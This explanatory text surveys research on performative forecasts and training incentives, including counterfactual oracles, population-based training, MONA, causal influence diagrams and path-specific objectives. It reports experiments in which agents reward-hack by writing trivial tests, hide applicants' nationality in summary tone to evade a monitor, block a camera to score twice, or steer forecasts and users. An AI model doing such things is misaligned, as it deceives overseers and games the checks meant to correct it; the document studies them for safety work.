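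Asking again after an erasure defeats the purpose. If the oracle expects people to put the same question to a second oracle, its forecast will take the second oracle's answer into account. Hudson and Treutlein describe two companies that each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own answer will go unread but that people will see the other's. The only mutually consistent forecasts are then typically fixed points again. In the bank example, if each oracle expects the other to announce 98%, both are right to forecast 98%.

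### Limiting the possible answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also propose a "low-bandwidth" oracle, which can only choose from a list of answers that its designers consider safe. If the list contains only "yes" and "no", it is hard to see how an answer could persuade anyone to do anything. The reward must cover one question at a time, or the oracle might give a series of answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. The same problem can arise when a long answer is split between two oracles. If a five-bit answer is safe and a question has 1,024 possible answers (ten bits), two oracles can supply five bits each, but only if the designers can check and reward the first half before asking for the second.

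A short list limits how much harm an answer can do, but it doesn't remove the reward for influence. If an oracle gets a point for correctly predicting whether the bank will fail, it has a 98% chance of getting the point by answering "yes" and a 90% chance by answering "no". Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions where announcing an answer doesn't change which answer is best. They think the worst questions to ask are those where an answer can make an unlikely event likely.

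The design has an advantage over the counterfactual oracle, because people can use the answer and still score it. To find promising research projects, for example, they could fund the project the oracle picks from a list along with a random one from the same list, and reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out.

### Forecasts for each possible reaction

The forecast affects the bank through its customers, so one can make a separate forecast for each way they might act. "If there is a run, the chance of failure is 98%, and if there isn't, it is 10%" is true whether or not anyone reads it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows when this works. If one knows only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional forecast is guaranteed to exist exactly when the conditions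 block every path from the forecast to the outcome. For example, conditioning on the customers' actions alone isn't enough if the forecast also leads regulators to step in.

Their example is a forecast of Covid cases. Suppose officials impose social distancing whenever the forecast chance of a large outbreak exceeds 50%, and distancing always prevents one. Then no single forecast can be right, because a high one leads officials to prevent the outbreak and a low one allows it. But a pair of forecasts, few cases with distancing and many without, is correct whatever the officials do.

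Even when a correct forecast exists, it may not score best. If an oracle forecasts what would happen under each of several conditions, only one of them comes about, so the oracle can improve its score by steering people toward the condition that is easier to forecast. Hudson recounts an example by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm in which a decision maker chooses between action X, which leads to a good result 50% of the time, and action Y, which does so 25% of the time. If the forecaster is honest, the decision maker chooses X, and the forecaster's expected logarithmic loss is 0.69. If the forecaster falsely puts X at 20%, the decision maker chooses Y, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The lie is never discovered because X is never tried. Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule for a single forecaster can prevent this if the decision maker always takes the action that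 looks best.

Some earlier proposals avoid this result by having the decision maker choose at random, giving every action some chance, which means it occasionally takes terrible ones. Others give the forecaster a share of the decision maker's utility, which requires writing that utility down.

### Two forecasters in competition

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and giving each one its own score minus the average score of the others, so that the final scores always add up to zero. If one forecaster steers the decision toward a case that is easier to predict, prediction becomes easier for all of them and the advantage cancels out. A forecaster can therefore gain only by being more accurate than the others.

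In the example, suppose the decision maker uses the more optimistic of two forecasts for each action. Forecaster A lies and puts X at 20%, while B honestly says 50%. The decision maker still picks X, and A's expected loss is 0.92 against B's 0.69, so A is 0.22 behind. If A instead exaggerates Y, say to 60%, the decision maker picks Y, but A is then scored on a false forecast and ends up 0.25 behind. If both forecasters falsely put X at 20%, neither gains anything, and either could get ahead by telling the truth.

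Hudson proves that in every equilibrium the decision maker takes the action that is actually best and all forecasters are honest about it. Among symmetric rules, only zero-sum ones can achieve this, so the incentive is unlikely to arise by accident. The basic version ensures only that forecasters gain nothing by lying about the actions not taken. If the decision maker chooses at random among the actions it finds acceptable, forecasters have a reason to be honest about those too.

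The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. A professor who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves room for the forecast to affect what he orders. Longer lists needn't be much work, since the decision maker can repeatedly compare one half of the remaining actions with the other, which takes about ten comparisons for a thousand actions.

Hudson tested zero-sum training in an artificial environment with eight actions and eight outcomes, and deliberately let the gradient flow through the forecast's effect on the decision. Models trained in the usual way became very accurate about the chosen action, but their accuracy over all actions rose at first and then dropped sharply, and the user's utility stopped improving. With zero-sum training, accuracy over all actions and the user's utility both kept rising.

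In another experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model removed more of the steering, and removed it faster, than cutting the gradient through the decision. Competition against an exact copy did no better than cutting the gradient, as expected, because the two methods have nearly the same gradient. The theory assumes that all forecasters know the true probabilities, which nobody can assume outside a toy environment, but the result with slightly different forecasts suggests that small disagreements do little harm.

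Boeken and colleagues propose a way to score a forecaster without competitors. The score estimates the gap between the forecast p and the resulting probability f(p), and ignores how unpredictable the outcome is. For a coin, one can announce p and toss twice. With y = 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the product (p − y₁)(p − y₂) averages (p − f(p))². This is zero at every fixed point and positive everywhere else, so the forecaster gains nothing by choosing the fixed point at 98% over the one at 10%. The method requires two independent outcomes under the same forecast, which a one-off event such as the failure of a particular bank can't provide.

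### Markets with many small traders

A prediction market spreads the influence over many forecasters. Oesterheld and colleagues model one in which the public forecast is an average of the traders' forecasts, weighted by their capital. A trader with a share w of the capital has the same share of the influence, so the limit on its error shrinks in proportion to w. If all traders are small, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point, much as competition among firms brought their forecasts close to the stable one.

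One large trader can make the market's forecast less accurate. Suppose one trader holds half the capital and many tiny traders hold the rest. For the coin with a fixed point of 60% and a slope of a quarter, the large trader forecasts 61.7% in equilibrium, and the small ones forecast 60.2%, which is the true chance. The market's forecast is 61.0%, which is less accurate than most traders' forecasts. Readers could use the small traders' forecasts instead, but if everyone did, those forecasts would become the ones that influence the outcome.

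Small traders have no reason to steer the market toward a particular fixed point, but they don't steer it away from one either. If the market already puts the bank's failure at 98%, each trader does best by agreeing. Traders also have to be independent. A thousand copies of one model, each with a thousandth of the capital, count as small traders only if each copy ignores that the others will make the same forecast.

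### Asking about a world without the forecast

The remaining approach keeps the scoring the same and changes the question the model is asked. Hubinger and colleagues treat a language model as a predictor of what text would appear in the world, conditional on the text in its prompt. The model infers what kind of world would contain the prompt and continues the text accordingly. In principle, a prompt could describe a world in which the model's forecast has no effect.

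The simplest condition is that nobody reads the forecast. But people rarely ignore a powerful predictor, so a model might infer from this condition that something unusual has happened, perhaps that a deceptive AI has taken control. Its output would then be a forecast of what that AI would write. To give the condition an ordinary explanation, people could commit in advance to ignoring some forecasts at random, as with the counterfactual oracle, and then condition on a random device having selected this forecast to be ignored. The model may still assign some probability to the device not being random. Other predictors in the imagined world can also restore the influence if they forecast what this model would have output and those forecasts are published. Hubinger and colleagues therefore think the condition has to rule out powerful AI systems altogether.

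Another option is to ask the model only about the past, which no forecast can change. If the question is about the period between the end of the training data and the model's completion, the answer isn't in the data, but few useful questions concern so short a period. Questions about earlier periods can cover more, such as a history in which AI research never took off, but the model has to disregard the real history in its training data. Because the model also has evidence that it exists, its predictions might make every imagined history lead to its creation.

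Models may not interpret such conditions as intended. In tests reported by Hubinger and colleagues, an early GPT-3.5 model often judged newspaper articles dated after 2022 to be inauthentic but accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Given a headline from 2050, such a model would write what someone today might make up about 2050. They held this conclusion only weakly, and suggested marking all training texts with their true dates and sources so that a model would be more likely to treat a later date as real.

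Ideally the model would never consider the effect of its forecast, whatever the question. Hudson and Treutlein call this "consequence-blindness". They don't know how to train for it, and Hubinger and colleagues add that it is hard even to define, because a forecast can affect its own outcome through its readers, through other AI systems that anticipate it, and through the questions people ask next. Conditioning can block some of these paths, but the more it blocks, the less the imagined world resembles the real one. Hudson and Treutlein note that a world without AI might still produce useful safety research, but it would produce little on how to delay the deployment of advanced AI.

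## Outer training loops and longer horizons

A training algorithm that ignores a model's effect on its future data is often part of a larger process. Developers may train many models at once, discard those with poor results and copy the rest. This slower outer loop can bring back the indirect term that the training algorithm, or inner loop, leaves out.

Suppose several forecasters learn the coin whose stable forecast is 60%. Each takes small gradient steps on observed tosses, and noise leaves some at 58% and others at 62%. These gradient steps, the inner loop, pull both groups back toward 60%. But the expected loss is 0.2412 at 58% and 0.2392 at 62%, because the higher forecast makes the outcome more predictable. An outer loop that copies the forecasters with the lowest loss therefore pushes the group toward 65%, where expected loss is lowest.

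### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested this in simple simulations. Their title refers to changes in a learner's data that its own behavior causes. Such changes can be welcome, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. The worry is that a learner will improve its score by changing the task in a way its designers didn't intend. Krueger and colleagues describe an incentive for a behavior as:

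- present, if the behavior would improve the learner's performance
- revealed, if the learner would pick up the behavior more often than chance, given enough capacity and training (otherwise the incentive is hidden)
- pursued, if the learner actually behaves that way

Suppose a news site scores its recommender on how well it predicts clicks. If some readers are easier to predict than others, the recommender could score higher by driving the others away. Training doesn't reward this when the learner's updates ignore who visits tomorrow, but an outer loop that compares recommenders after their audiences have changed can. Even then, a recommender may not learn to do it, perhaps because it is too hard to work out which articles drive people away.

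Hiding an incentive doesn't rule out the behavior. For example, a recommender with no incentive to change its readers' interests may still change them by accident. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding the incentive to rewarding a recommender for preserving people's interests, since people also change their minds for good reasons.

### Population-based training

The main outer loop in the experiments is population-based training, which works as follows:

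1. Several learners train in parallel for a fixed number of steps, called the interval.
2. The outer loop scores each learner.
3. It overwrites the worst 20% with copies of learners from the best 20%. The copies include both the parameters and the hyperparameters, which are settings of the training process such as the learning rate.
4. It changes every learner's hyperparameters slightly at random, and training resumes.

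Population-based training selects a model's parameters directly, many times in one run. This gives it more control over what the learners end up doing than many other methods for tuning hyperparameters, which affect parameters only indirectly.

### A forecast that makes later data easier

In the first test, a learner forecasts two random numbers each round, and its loss is the squared error. Both numbers average zero, so the most accurate forecast is zero for each. But if the learner forecasts above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round.

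If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, accurate forecasts lose 2 per round on average. A learner that always forecasts slightly more than 0.5 for the second number loses about 1.25 on that number and nothing on the first. It does worse than accurate forecasting in the current round but better from the next round on.

Learners almost never exploited this when trained with gradient descent alone, but often did when population-based training was added with a large population. The outer loop scored only the last round of each interval, but a learner that forecast above 0.5 in that round had probably also done so in the round before, and was already benefiting from it.

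### A game against one's past self

The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player's opponent is its own previous move. The rewards are:

| Previous move | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated | 0 | 1/2 |
| Defected | −1 | −1/2 |

Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by 1. Constant cooperation earns 0 per round, and constant defection earns −1/2. A player that cooperates with probability p earns (p − 1)/2 on average. The slope of this average in p has a direct term of −1/2, the reward lost by cooperating now, and an indirect term of +1, the reward gained in the next round.

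Krueger and colleagues used an inner loop that counted only the current reward, so it should have learned to defect, which is the intended behavior in this test. If the learner cooperates, it has been optimized for later rewards too.

The policy-gradient learners defected without an outer loop, but many cooperated with population-based training. Cooperation was more common in larger populations, which are more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner for the outer loop to copy. It was also more common with shorter intervals between selections, and it required both a large enough population and a short enough interval.

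Cooperation appeared even when the interval was a single round and the outer loop used only that round's reward. Suppose five learners always cooperate until one switches to defecting. It earns 1/2, so the outer loop copies it over one of the cooperators. In the next round the copy also earns 1/2, but the original defector earns −1/2. In the round after that, both defectors earn −1/2 while the cooperators earn 0, and the outer loop starts replacing defectors with cooperators. One round's reward is enough because it depends on the learner's previous move, and a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round.

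A longer horizon can also produce cooperation. In a separate experiment, Krueger and colleagues replaced population-based training with an outer policy-gradient method that maximized total reward over the interval. Cooperation appeared only when the interval was longer than one round.

### Cooperation without an outer loop

Q-learning sometimes cooperated without an outer loop, even though it also counted only the current reward. In three of five runs, it kept cooperating 80 to 90% of the time.

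If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, the learner would estimate the value of defecting at 0 and that of cooperating at −1/2, and would defect. But the learner usually repeats its last move, so its estimate for each move mostly reflects rounds in which it had just made the same move. While it is mostly cooperating, an occasional random defection earns 1/2 and raises its estimate for defecting. Once that estimate exceeds the one for cooperating, the learner switches to defecting, earns −1/2 per round and soon switches back. In the cooperative runs, both estimates stayed around −0.07.

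This result is more fragile than the ones with an outer loop. Across 30 runs, including the first five, 10 learners mostly cooperated. Krueger and colleagues also had to start the learner in the cooperative state, with an artificial memory of having earned −1/2 by defecting after a defection. Without this start, it always learned to defect. Still, some learners kept cooperating for 50,000 rounds, so setting the weight on future rewards to zero does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

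### A simulated news site

The third experiment simulated a news site with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Each time the site put an article at the top, the reader's interest in that topic grew. The chance that readers of that type would come back depended on how much the article interested them. The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the outer loop copied the most accurate of 20 recommenders, without changing any hyperparameters.

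Krueger and colleagues built the simulation so that any recommender would change its readers. They tested whether the outer loop would increase that change, and it did. In 20 pairs of runs with matched random seeds, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but readers' interests also shifted faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster. The audience typically collapsed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps.

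At equal accuracy, the outer loop increased the shift among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate and reduced it among the rest. Krueger and colleagues conclude that only fairly strong recommenders can exploit the incentive. Causation could also explain part of the pattern in the other direction, since a uniform audience is easier to predict and makes a recommender more accurate. The results also require a roughly even mix of readers at the start and an audience that changes faster than individual interests do.

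### Context swapping

To hide the incentive again, Krueger and colleagues propose context swapping:

1. Run as many copies of the environment as there are learners.
2. Let each learner act once in its current copy and collect the reward.
3. Move every learner to the next copy in a fixed rotation.
4. Use more copies than there are steps in the interval, so that no learner returns to a copy before the outer loop selects.

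In the prisoner's dilemma, the benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner arrives next. A single defector among cooperators always follows a cooperator, so it earns 1/2 every round, while the cooperator that follows it earns −1. The outer loop ranks learners against each other, so it now favors defection.

This reduced the unwanted behavior in both tests to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, although cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and an interval of one round. It also kept every Q-learning run from cooperating most of the time.

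On the news site, context swapping did not significantly change how fast or how far the readers shifted under population-based training. Without population-based training, it mainly made learning harder. The 20 copies of the site started with the same readers but drifted apart, so a recommender kept moving to audiences that needed different predictions. Krueger and colleagues consider context swapping unsuitable for such cases, which is a serious limitation because real audiences also differ and change.

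### The horizon as a boundary in time

The horizon, meaning how far ahead training counts rewards, is also a boundary. When an agent acts over several steps, ordinary reinforcement learning gives early actions credit for later rewards. An early action can therefore be reinforced for making a later reward easier to get, even if it does so by undermining the evaluation.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose to cut this connection. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. At each step, the two methods maximize:

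- ordinary reinforcement learning: reward now + expected later rewards
- MONA: reward now + the overseer's approval of the action

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward through an undesired strategy that requires at least two steps working together. The overseer's approval is a judgment of how useful an action will be later, made without seeing the consequences. The agent can still learn long plans, but only ones whose steps each look sensible to the overseer.

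In the first of three experiments, a language model wrote ten tests for a programming task and then a program. The program's reward depended on how many of those tests it passed. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how well they covered the task. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests. When the task was to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using an already sorted list, and then wrote a program that returned its input unchanged. With MONA, the test-writing step got no credit for the program's reward. The model's measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests.

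In the second experiment, a model summarized a loan application and then decided on the loan from its own summary. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality in the summary. In the artificial data, the correct decision matched the applicant's nationality every time but their cash flow only 70% of the time. With 1 point for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, the best possible average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

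The MONA model scored about 0.4. The ordinary model scored higher by hiding nationality in the tone of its summaries, which were more negative for English applicants than for otherwise identical Welsh ones. When Farquhar and colleagues switched only the nationalities, only the ordinary model's score dropped sharply. The monitor hardly ever penalized either model. In one run, a mistake in the code rewarded mentions of nationality and the ordinary model still hid it, so the monitor's penalty can't be the whole reason for the hiding. The model probably avoided mentioning nationality even before this training.

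In the third experiment, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score with both. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the final rates from the original team's released data. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning blocked the camera and hacked the reward 91.5% of the time, and did the task as intended 7.7% of the time. The agent trained with MONA never hacked the reward and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

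Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA agents avoid the hack only because they never come across it. They started MONA training from a policy that always hacked, and it unlearned the behavior.

### The overseer's foresight

MONA's protection depends on the overseer not basing approval on outcomes. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made the decision from each summary, and the result served as the approval. The hack came back because the summarizing model learned to influence the frozen copy through its tone. In the extreme, basing approval on outcomes would turn MONA back into ordinary reinforcement learning.

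The drawback of MONA is that the agent can't learn good plans that the overseer doesn't understand. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. It looked like a mistake to top players at first, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Because of this limitation, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, whose hacks developers could still mostly detect and correct.

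A MONA agent can still do better than its overseer. If the approval for each action equals the reward an expert would go on to earn after it, a perfectly trained agent earns at least as much as the expert, because at each step it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards.

A compromise is to count rewards a few steps ahead. On the grid, agents with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but lengthening it too far brought back the camera hack. But a longer horizon doesn't always raise the total reward. In one small example, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91 because a better second step leads it into a bad third step.

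The grid experiments used approval computed from a policy that already did the task correctly. Heath replaced this with approval from simple classifiers trained on examples. The best agent never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Its training was hundreds of times shorter than in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. An agent that usually fails has little chance to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that MONA is safe with an imperfect overseer.

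Another approach keeps the long horizon but combines the rewards differently. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes work on models that receive a score for each reasoning step. Training usually adds up the scores of the remaining steps, so a model can make up for a bad step with several that merely look good. Using the lowest remaining score instead substantially reduced reward hacking.

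None of these methods prevents a hack that takes only one step. In the programming experiment, a MONA model could still write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. Farquhar and colleagues expect such hacks to be easier to detect, as long as the steps are small enough for the overseer to judge.

### People as an outer loop

Developers also select among models by hand. They try different hyperparameters, save checkpoints (copies of a model at different points in training) and release the version with the best results. Searching over hyperparameters affects a model's parameters only indirectly, but choosing a checkpoint selects them directly, as population-based training does.

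*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which training a language model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. The researchers saved a checkpoint every five steps and looked for the last one with no significant loss of alignment. By that checkpoint, the models that became misaligned had learned 93% of the task on average. If developers test for an unwanted behavior, they can therefore avoid it by selecting an earlier checkpoint and still keep most of what the model learned about the task.

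If the test is imperfect, selection can also favor models that only look good. *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (Eicher, 2026) simulated models as collections of "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value. Models with higher test scores left more copies. When scores were unrelated to true value, the share of beliefs that scored well but were harmful rose from an expected 25% to about 35%. In a version where 10% of the available beliefs came from a deliberately deceptive group, harmful beliefs that scored well made up 32% at the end, though some of these may have come from the other groups, because the measure counts any harmful belief with a good score. The simulation contained no real models, so it shows how selection could have this effect but not how often it does.

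None of these studies measured whether selection by people teaches models to change their future data. This possibility is an inference from the experiments with population-based training. The inference is strongest when a company tests each version on a separate group of users for long enough that the users change, then keeps the version with the best results. It doesn't apply when the company compares versions on old records, because no version can affect them.

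Selection by people is also much weaker than population-based training, which may compare a thousand learners repeatedly. A team that compares a few versions once may not notice a performance difference as small as the one between the coin's stable and optimal forecasts. Large online services do have enough users to detect such differences, and training on user feedback can give a model similar information without an outer loop.

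The same reasoning applies to MONA. If developers trained several MONA models and kept the one whose programs most often passed the tests it had written, they would favor models that happened to write easy tests. Training would still optimize writing the tests and writing the program separately, but selection would reward the two steps together. Choosing the model by its results on independent tests would avoid this.

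## Causal influence diagrams

A recommender on a news site affects readers' interests, how often they return and what they click. When an action has several effects, it is hard to tell which ones training gives the system an incentive to cause. Causal influence diagrams are graphs for working this out from a system's design, often before anyone trains it.

### How to draw one

Decision analysts developed influence diagrams to help people make better choices. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a causal version for the opposite purpose, which is to predict what a system will do if training makes it good at its objective. The graph has three kinds of node:

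- squares for decisions, which the agent chooses
- diamonds for utilities, whose sum the agent maximizes
- circles for chance variables, meaning everything else

An arrow into a circle or a diamond means that the variable at its tail can affect the one it points to. An arrow into a square is an information link, usually drawn as a dashed line, and means that the agent observes the variable at its tail before deciding. Arrows never form a loop, and none lead out of a diamond.

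In the diagram of the two-road model, the forecast is a square, the traffic is a circle and the accuracy score is a diamond. One arrow runs from the forecast to the score, another from the forecast to the traffic, and a third from the traffic to the score. The direct route from forecast to score corresponds to the direct term of the gradient, and the route through traffic corresponds to the indirect term. If the service trains on old records, its forecast can't affect the traffic in them, so the arrow from forecast to traffic disappears and only the direct route remains.

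The full mathematical model gives each circle and diamond an equation that determines its value from the variables that point to it and some independent noise. A square has no equation until the agent picks a policy. Researchers still use this notation for new problems. For example, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses it to formalize the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

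### Control incentives

An agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable X if it can influence X and this influence matters for its utility. Everitt and colleagues prove that a graph with one decision allows such an incentive exactly when it contains a directed path

decision → … → X → … → utility.

Formally, let U be the agent's utility, and let U(X_d) be what its utility would be if X responded as though the agent had chosen d, while everything else responded to its actual choice. There is an incentive if, given what the agent has observed, the expected values of U(X_d) and U differ under every optimal policy.

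Without a path in the graph, no set of equations produces an incentive. Saying that a graph "allows" an incentive means only that at least one set of equations produces it, and the real system's equations may not. A graph can therefore rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists or show how strong it is. Even if an incentive is real, it may be that no learner pursues it.

Value of control is a broader concept that applies to a variable X whenever the agent would benefit from setting X directly. The navigation service could forecast better if it could clear the accident from the main road, but its forecasts can't do that. Carey, Langlois and colleagues argue in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (2020) that earlier work based on value of control overstated the incentives that shape an agent's policy. The path criterion leaves out variables that the agent can't affect. *The Reasons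 that Agents Act* (2024) finds that a formal definition of intention has the same graphical criterion.

To analyze an agent that makes several decisions, one can pick a single decision and assume a fixed policy for the later ones. The agent's future choices then become part of the environment. Farquhar and colleagues used the criterion to compare MONA, their method for short-sighted training, with ordinary reinforcement learning. An ordinary agent has a control incentive over the current and all later states and rewards. A MONA agent has a control incentive over only the current state, the current reward and the overseer's approval, so it still has an incentive to make its current action look good to the overseer.

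### What an agent would want to know

The same graphs show which facts an agent would use. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a university predicts applicants' grades from their high school and gender. The prediction is the decision, and its accuracy is the utility. Race affects which high school a student attends, and the high school affects grades through the quality of education. Gender has no effect on grades.

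A variable has value of information if the agent could do better by observing it before deciding. The high school has value of information, but gender doesn't. Race doesn't either, because it is related to grades only through the high school, which the predictor already observes.

The general test is whether any path between the variable and the utility stays open, given the decision and the agent's other observations. An observed variable in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the path. Where two arrows meet (A → B ← C), the path is open only if the agent has observed B or something B affects. If every path is blocked, the variable has no value of information.

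A response incentive exists when every optimal policy would change its decision in response to some change in a variable, whether or not the agent observes that variable. You can find one by deleting the information links that carry nothing useful and looking for a directed path from the variable to the decision. Race has such a path through the high school, so every optimal predictor responds to race without observing it. Everitt and colleagues show that this makes every optimal policy counterfactually unfair, meaning that a different race would sometimes have led to a different prediction.

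If the university hides the high school from the predictor, there is no longer a path from race to the prediction, so there is no longer a response incentive on race. But race now has value of information, and the predictor would use it if it got access. Response incentives can also be desirable, as when a system should respond to its shutdown button.

### Posts, opinions and clicks

The main example in *Agent Incentives* is a recommender that chooses a series of posts. It observes a model of the user's original opinions. The posts affect the user's opinions, and the clicks depend on both the posts and the changed opinions. The graph therefore contains the path

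posts → influenced opinions → clicks,

which allows a control incentive over the user's opinions.

Suppose the recommender shows two posts. The user clicks on a calm post 50% of the time and on an angry post 40% of the time, but the rate for an angry post rises to 80% once they have read another angry post. Two calm posts then get 1 click on average and two angry posts get 1.2, so a recommender that maximizes actual clicks shows the angry ones. If the recommender showed the angry posts but the user's opinions responded as though the posts had been calm, it would get only 0.8 clicks. Because this is less than 1.2, the control incentive is real in this case.

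Everitt and colleagues propose instead rewarding the recommender for the clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. In the new graph, predicted clicks have incoming arrows from the posts and this model, but not from the user's influenced opinions. In the example, two calm posts score 1 and two angry posts score 0.8, so the recommender shows the calm ones.

Replacing actual clicks with predicted clicks in the score moves the boundary between policy and environment. A score based on actual clicks includes the indirect effect that posts have by changing the user's opinions. Predicted clicks take those opinions as given, so the indirect term disappears, although the user responds to posts just as before.

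A commenter on *Counterfactual Control Incentives*, a 2021 post by Armstrong and Gorman, points out that the redesigned graph still has an arrow from posts to influenced opinions. If the user had clicked on angry posts 60% of the time from the start, the redesigned recommender would have shown angry posts for that reason alone, and the user's opinions would still have changed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) defines incentives for influence more broadly, to include such side effects. The narrower definition is better for finding out whether a system benefits from changing people, but designers need the broader one to find out whether people will change.

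### Path-specific objectives

The frozen click model is one way to make an agent ignore a particular effect of its actions. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives a general method of doing this for effects on "delicate" variables. A variable is delicate if it is hard to write a good reward for it and an agent could easily harm it by influencing it deliberately. Political beliefs may be an example. Others include a market price that it would be illegal to manipulate and the program that computes the agent's own reward.

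Let a be an action, ā a default action and Z the delicate variable. The two objectives are:

- ordinary: U(a, Z(a))
- path-specific: U(a, Z(ā))

The agent still gets credit for its action's effects through other routes, but Z takes the value it would have had under the default action. The full definition also subtracts the utility of the default action. This subtraction doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every a. In multi-step problems, the method also removes indirect effects on Z, such as those through the rest of the state, and assumes a fixed policy for later actions.

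In one example, an agent is trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1 and the short path gives 10, but a person is blocking the short path. The agent can push the person into the river, which earns no reward in itself, and then take the short path. An ordinary agent does this and gets 10. If the person's position is treated as delicate, with a default of staying where they are, the short path gives no reward, so the agent takes the long one.

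The agent still adapts if the person ends up in the river for another reason. When the researchers made the agent act at random 10% of the time, it sometimes barged by accident and then deliberately took the short path, which raised its average reward to 1.43. A penalty of 11 for barging would have prevented the behavior just as well in this toy problem, but the method is for variables where nobody knows how to write the penalty.

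### Choosing the baseline

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt describe three ways to set the delicate variable:

- simulate how it would change under a trusted default policy
- apply a rule for how it tends to change by itself
- keep it at its current value

They consider the first the most principled, but it requires a good simulation. The frozen click model is an example of the third. They also count decoupled approval as a version of the first, with a second draw from the agent's own policy as the default. Context swapping is similar, but it weakens the incentive without removing it, because learners eventually return to the same copies of the environment.

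The two-road model shows how much the baseline matters. The service always minimizes squared error, but the traffic used to score its announcement differs from row to row.

| Traffic used in the score | Resulting announcement |
|---|---|
| Traffic if nobody announced anything | 80% |
| Traffic under the previous announcement, updated each round | 60% |
| Traffic that the announcement itself produces | 57.5% |

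The first row is the counterfactual oracle's forecast, the second is the stable forecast, and the third is the optimal forecast. The first two remove the control incentive over traffic, but they differ by 20 points. The stable forecast also has a technical drawback, because the standard convergence proofs for reinforcement learning require a baseline that doesn't depend on the current policy.

Estimating the objective can be harder than defining it. Suppose an action affects a user's loyalty to a site, which affects both future clicks and future beliefs. The formula computes clicks from the loyalty that follows the actual action, and beliefs from the loyalty that would follow the default action. No real user can have both, so with more than one time step, experiments can't identify the objective without further assumptions, although a simulator can compute it.

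Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested the method on the simulated news site from the work on population-based training. They treated readers' interests as delicate but not readers' loyalty, since they considered it fine to win loyalty through good service. All three baselines reduced the drift in interests without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and they lengthened training by less than 15%. Context swapping slowed the drift at first, but by the end it had increased both the drift and the recommenders' accuracy.

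Interests still drifted under every method, even when the recommendations were random. Removing the incentive to influence a variable makes a system safe only if the variable is stable, meaning that influence the system has no incentive to exert rarely does harm. Stability is hard to prove. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt suggest that it may be a reasonable assumption for political preferences, which already withstand influence from many directions. But they also describe a case where it fails, because the posts that most interest someone with a certain worldview may happen to radicalize them.

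Someone also has to decide which variables are delicate. If loyalty to a news site turned out to be a form of compulsive use, the experiment would have protected the wrong variable. The researchers call this choice of variables a complicated ethical decision, and the graph doesn't determine the answer.

### Which nodes are decisions?

So far the modeler has decided which nodes are squares. Kenton and colleagues give a procedure for finding the squares by experiment. It is based on their test for agents, which checks whether a system adapts when its actions have different consequences.

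In one example, a mouse starts in the middle of a row of three squares and can go left or right, but ice makes it slip the other way 25% of the time. The cheese is on the right with 90% probability, so the mouse finds it 70% of the time by going right (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and 30% of the time by going left. If someone usually puts the cheese on the left instead and the mouse learns this, the mouse will go left.

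To represent this, Kenton and colleagues give every variable a mechanism, a second variable that determines how the first depends on its causes. The mechanism of the mouse's position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism of its choice is its policy. The procedure is as follows:

1. For each pair of variables, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed and change one. If the other changes, draw an arrow.
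2. For each arrow from the mechanism of W to the mechanism of V, stop W from affecting anything further and check whether the response remains.
3. Then stop V from affecting anything and check whether the response disappears.
4. If the arrow passes both tests, mark V as a decision and W as a utility. Variables connected by such arrows belong to the same agent.

The mouse's policy responds to where people put the cheese, and the arrow from cheese placement to policy passes both tests. The policy responds to the ice only as long as the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese. The arrow from ice to policy therefore fails the first test, so the position is a means and not a utility.

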